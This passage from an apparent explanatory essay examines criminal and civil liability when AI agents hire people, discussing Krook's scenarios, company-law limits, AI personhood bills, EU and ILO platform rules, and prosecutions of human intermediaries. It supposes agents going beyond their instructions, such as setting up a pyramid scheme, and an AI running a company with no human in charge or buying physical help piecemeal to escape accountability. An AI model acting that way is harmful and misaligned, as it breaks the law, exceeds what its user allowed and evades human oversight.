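- A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money." It sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people to establish the company and organize the meetings. The user never intended a crime and is shocked to find out.
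- Nobody can identify the user, so nobody can tell whether the agent followed its instructions or departed from them. The hired people may be the only ones the police can find.
- A user starts a team of agents, which give orders to other agents, which hire people. Each person knows a small part of the plan, and the user may not have foreseen the result.

The paper later adds a user who deliberately orders a crime, and a group of users who each contribute something. In each of the five scenarios, it considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired person would be liable, which makes 20 outcomes. It finds clear liability in one, no liability in nine, and conditional liability in ten, mostly depending on what someone knew or intended.

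The count of nine overstates the gap because five of the nine are the AI agent, counted once per scenario, which no court could convict anyway. A better test is whether anyone in a scenario would answer for the crime. In all five scenarios, the hired people could answer for it if they knew enough. The gap therefore exists only when they know nothing and the user is innocent or missing.

Krook also relies on some English law that has changed. One passage, based on a 1985 case, suggests that users are responsible for a further crime if they foresaw it as possible. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled that foresight is only evidence of intent, which makes the gap slightly wider. Another passage suggests that people who helped prepare a bank robbery are generally immune if it never happens. A 2007 statute made it an offense to help with a crime one expects to happen, whether or not it does, which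 narrows the gap.

People who think existing law is sufficient would probably answer that the first scenario is less puzzling than it looks. A user who discovers the pyramid scheme and keeps the money has acquired a guilty mind. One who shuts it down and repays the victims has done little that deserves prison, and the victims can still sue. The unidentified user is a bigger problem, but new rules on intent wouldn't solve it, because the police would have the same trouble identifying a human buyer who had ordered the work directly.

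The third scenario is harder to dismiss. If a user couldn't have foreseen what the agents would do, the victims might lose in civil court too, because negligence normally depends on foreseeable harm. The developer can also argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, and that somebody else's agents were involved.

### Proposals for new liability

Krook wants to close the gap by making users, developers and hired people liable more often, and rejects the idea of punishing AI agents themselves. If a court banned one copy, its user could just open a new chat, while banning the whole model would take it away from millions of other users, even though it had worked properly for them. Krook is more sympathetic to a proposal to group all of a user's agents into one legal entity that has its own money and that a court could fine, but still wants the user to be liable.

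Where the risk is common knowledge, Krook proposes strict liability for users, which means liability without proof of intent or carelessness. One model is Britain's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a tiger has to pay for the damage it does, however careful they were. The keeper of a dog usually has to pay only if they knew it was dangerous in some unusual way. Krook's version seems closer to the rule for dogs, since it depends on the user knowing the agent was dangerous. It would help little in the pyramid scheme case, where the agent had shown no sign of trouble. The rule for tigers would cover that case, but it might discourage people from using safe agents. Either rule would compensate the victims without convicting anyone of a crime.

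Krook also suggests making it an offense to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, while acknowledging that researchers do this for good reasons. Krook considers requiring human approval less promising, because agents make too many decisions for a person to review. That objection is weaker for hiring, where a person could approve each order above, say, $500 without reading every message.

Krook would hold developers strictly liable for society-wide harm, much as chemical manufacturers are for some pollution. Krook also borrows an Australian idea that a company's systems and policies can show its intentions, so a prosecutor wouldn't need to find one guilty executive. That idea seems reasonable for a developer that released an agent without testing it, but its effect is less clear when a well-tested agent still goes wrong.

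The proposal for hired people is the most doubtful. Krook expects courts to develop a duty to take reasonable care when working for an AI agent, for instance by questioning an offer to accept a huge money transfer. That duty is sensible, but the conclusion also proposes strict liability for some risks. Suppose this gave each errand a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a $50,000 fine. The expected cost would be $5, which is 20 percent of the pay for a $25 errand but less than 1 percent of the pay for an $800 painting job. Many people would stop running errands for strangers, and the law would punish those who knew least about the plan. Strict liability would, however, make it slower and more expensive for an AI system to buy physical help in small pieces.

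### A company with nobody in charge

An AI system might get past several of these checks if it could run its own company. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a "personless corporation" in 1986, as JURIST recounts. The imaginary company replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its shares, until it has no human staff, managers or owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice.

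Some company law makes it harder for a program to run a company. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation must be human. A British company needs at least one human director. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an American limited liability company is less restricted, because its members could agree to have it follow a program's decisions and then leave. Critics such as Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would read the statutes that way. Under a model law that many states have copied, such a company normally has to dissolve after 90 days without members. No court seems to have settled the question.

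Even if Bayern is right, the company would need a tax number, and the application has to name a responsible individual. A bank will generally also ask who controls the company. These requirements make it very hard to run a company with no human on record. But the named person might only approve whatever the software suggests, so it may already be possible to run a company without a human making the decisions. Prosecutors and creditors would look for the named person first.

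The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have enacted laws against legal personhood for AI. These laws prevent government bodies from recognizing an AI system as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and in June bills were pending in five more states. A Kentucky legislator has since proposed that AI should not be a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. No US federal statute makes an AI system a legal person or an employer.

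Two of the bills, one in the Ohio Legislature and one in the Missouri House of Representatives, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers. Neither, on its face, would stop a human director from doing everything an AI system recommends.

Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, objects that the personhood laws are permanent although the science of AI consciousness is unsettled. He suggests that they should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. But he accepts the main concern behind them, that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software. The laws change little about hiring, since AI systems couldn't employ anyone before them either.

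### Platform and employment law in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive regulates apps that organize paid work, online or in person. Governments had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. According to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, the four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, though several other countries already had some of the rules.

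The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is in national law. Germany and Denmark hadn't published drafts by December 1, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Late governments can face fines, and Germany had to pay €34 million in an earlier case about a whistleblower protection law.

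Under the EU directive, a person counts as an employee if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, according to the National Law Review. Platforms will have to declare work in the country where people do it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), which should make it harder to run a platform from abroad unnoticed.

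The directive defines a platform as a "natural or legal person," so a human being or a company has to answer for it. A marketplace like RentAHuman could fall under the directive for work done in the EU if it organizes the work and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. An AI agent that only places an order there would be a customer, and the directive contains few rules about customers.

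Regulators can already act under older laws. Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers, Simet and Bacciarelli report. They also describe Spain's attempt to collect about €450 million from the delivery company Glovo for treating employees as freelancers. Software made many of the decisions at these companies, but the authorities could still pursue the companies themselves.

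Layers of subcontractors can be a bigger obstacle than software to holding someone responsible for hired work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses German food delivery, where couriers may work for a subcontractor instead of the platform whose app they use. The upper house of the German parliament has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. Such a rule would let an injured pedestrian or an unpaid courier sue a large company.

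In June 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted Convention 193, a treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). The treaty binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't be in force before June 2027.

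The treaty text, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), also defines a platform as a legal or natural person. Its rules on automated firing are weaker than the European directive's. Workers can ask for a review when a platform closes their account or withholds pay, and there must be "appropriate human involvement," but a person doesn't have to make the original decision. Countries that allow intermediaries must decide which duties fall on the intermediary and which on the platform.

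California went beyond platforms on September 30, 2026, when its governor signed laws that bar employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss workers, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). The rule on firing is best known as the "No Robo Bosses Act" (Hale, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, 2026). An AI manager like the one in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop can still recommend a dismissal, but a person has to do more than pass it on. The rule applies only where there is an employer, and it doesn't create one when an AI system hires somebody without a company behind it.

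### Who the courts could reach

Buyers abroad have paid local people for illegal physical help, and prosecutions of these cases give some evidence on deterrence. Christina Chapman looked after dozens of laptops in her Arizona home for North Koreans doing remote jobs at American companies, and shipped other devices abroad. A federal court sentenced her in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. Three co-defendants, whom prosecutors had charged under aliases, remained at large.

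In a related case, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, arranged for people in other American homes to host laptops. Polish police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty in an American court in 2025.

The British case followed a fire in March 2024 at a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that held supplies for Ukraine. Dylan Earl, who organized the arson for Russia's Wagner Group, got 17 years in prison, and Jake Reeves, who helped, got 12. A jury convicted three other men of arson but acquitted the driver, who denied knowing about the plan. Juries don't give reasons, but his acquittal is what one would expect if the jurors believed him.

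| Case | What the buyer paid for | Who the courts punished | Who stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman, Arizona | Hosting and shipping laptops | Chapman | The North Korean workers and three co-defendants |
| Didenko, several US states | Arranging homes for laptops | Didenko, after extradition | The North Korean workers |
| Leyton, London | Setting fire to a warehouse | Earl, Reeves and three others | The Wagner Group's people abroad |

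The courts punished the people they could reach, including a middleman in a country willing to extradite him, but not the buyers at the top. Those buyers were unusually well protected because neither North Korea nor Russia is likely to extradite them. An ordinary company that ordered the same work from Canada would face a much greater risk of punishment. An AI system with no identifiable owner would be more like North Korea, because there would be nobody to arrest.

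Prison sentences could still limit such a system by deterring potential workers. The risk of eight and a half years in prison could put people off looking after laptops. But this works only on people who know or suspect what they are helping with, so it would do little about the harmless-looking listings on RentAHuman that Mehta and Deshkumar classed as reconnaissance.

Court records can't show how likely punishment is, because they leave out everyone the police never found. If ten people go to prison for a certain kind of work, the records look the same whether twenty people did it, a risk of one in two, or two thousand did, a risk of one in two hundred. The records also leave out people who turned down an offer after thinking about prison.
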